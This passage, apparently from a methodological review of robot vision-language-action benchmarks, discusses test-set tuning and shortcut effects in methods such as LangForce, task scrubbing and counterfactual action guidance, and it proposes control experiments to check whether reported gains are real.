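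| Pathway-separated guidance, $a$ and $b$ | Tasks and positions that partly overlap with the test | Same policy |
| LangForce, $\beta$ | Values compared in SimplerEnv, the source of its headline gain | Separate policy trained on LIBERO |

Robot researchers have mostly avoided the retraining fault, but LangForce is the exception. Its 98.4% on ordinary LIBERO doesn't show how the version with the headline gain would do on the tasks it was trained on. Guidance is simple to check because it changes only the run-time calculation. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* ran this check and found the 9-point loss with the training-free variant.

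Tuning on the test is as common as it was with VQA-CP, but its effect varies. Gerigk and colleagues reused the scrubbing weights from LIBERO on the physical robot, where the cues were cup colour and a towel instead of camera angle, so tuning on the physical test can't explain the large gains in crossed success there. But they used separate weights for RoboTwin, which for the three SmolVLA versions were between about a third and an eighth of the LIBERO weights. A weight that suits one cue may therefore work poorly for another.

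Fang and colleagues chose their guidance scales after comparing several values on π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT. They also used a scale of 1.5 for π0, which wasn't in that comparison. If they carried the value over without further tuning, π0 is the fairer test. With the vision-action variant, π0 touched the named object 8.5 points more often but completed the named task only 0.8 points more often. The benefit also appears smaller on another benchmark. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, the training-free variant raised π0.5's success by 5.6 points on LIBERO-CF and by 2.5 points on the changed tasks of LIBERO-PRO. Tuning may not be the only reason for that gap, because the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

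### Controls that would settle the doubts

Using more than two tasks per scene would make the reversal useless. If a scene has $K$ equally likely tasks, a policy that avoids the one suggested by the cue and chooses at random among the others is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

If a test never gives the familiar instruction, a policy that avoids the familiar task and guesses among the others will pick the right one 100% of the time with two tasks, 50% with three and 11% with ten. Tests should pair every scene with every instruction, including the familiar one, so that a policy can't gain by avoiding what it learned.

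Researchers could tune on some kinds of shift and test on others. They might choose a scrubbing weight using changed camera angles, then measure success with changed backgrounds, lighting and object positions. Testing on new trials with the same shift would protect against chance results but not against a setting that works only for that shift. Gerigk and colleagues came close to this design on their physical robot. Repeating it in RoboTwin with the LIBERO weights would show how well one setting transfers.

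Robot methods could be tested with irrelevant signals, as HINT and SCR were with random image regions. In task scrubbing, the classifier could learn to predict labels assigned to the demonstrations at random. If crossed success rose as much as with the real task labels, the gain would come from disturbing the image features in general. This control matters most for SmolVLA, which improved greatly in simulation even though it had taken no shortcut there.

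For counterfactual action guidance, the formula has an equivalent form that suggests a control:

$$a = a_{vl} + (w - 1)(a_{vl} - a_v).$$

Guidance adds the last term to the ordinary movement $a_{vl}$. Researchers could replace that term with a random movement of the same size. If the robot then abandoned the old task as often as it did with real guidance, that part of the effect would be disruption. If it also touched the named object as often, the extra touches would not be evidence that it was following the instruction.
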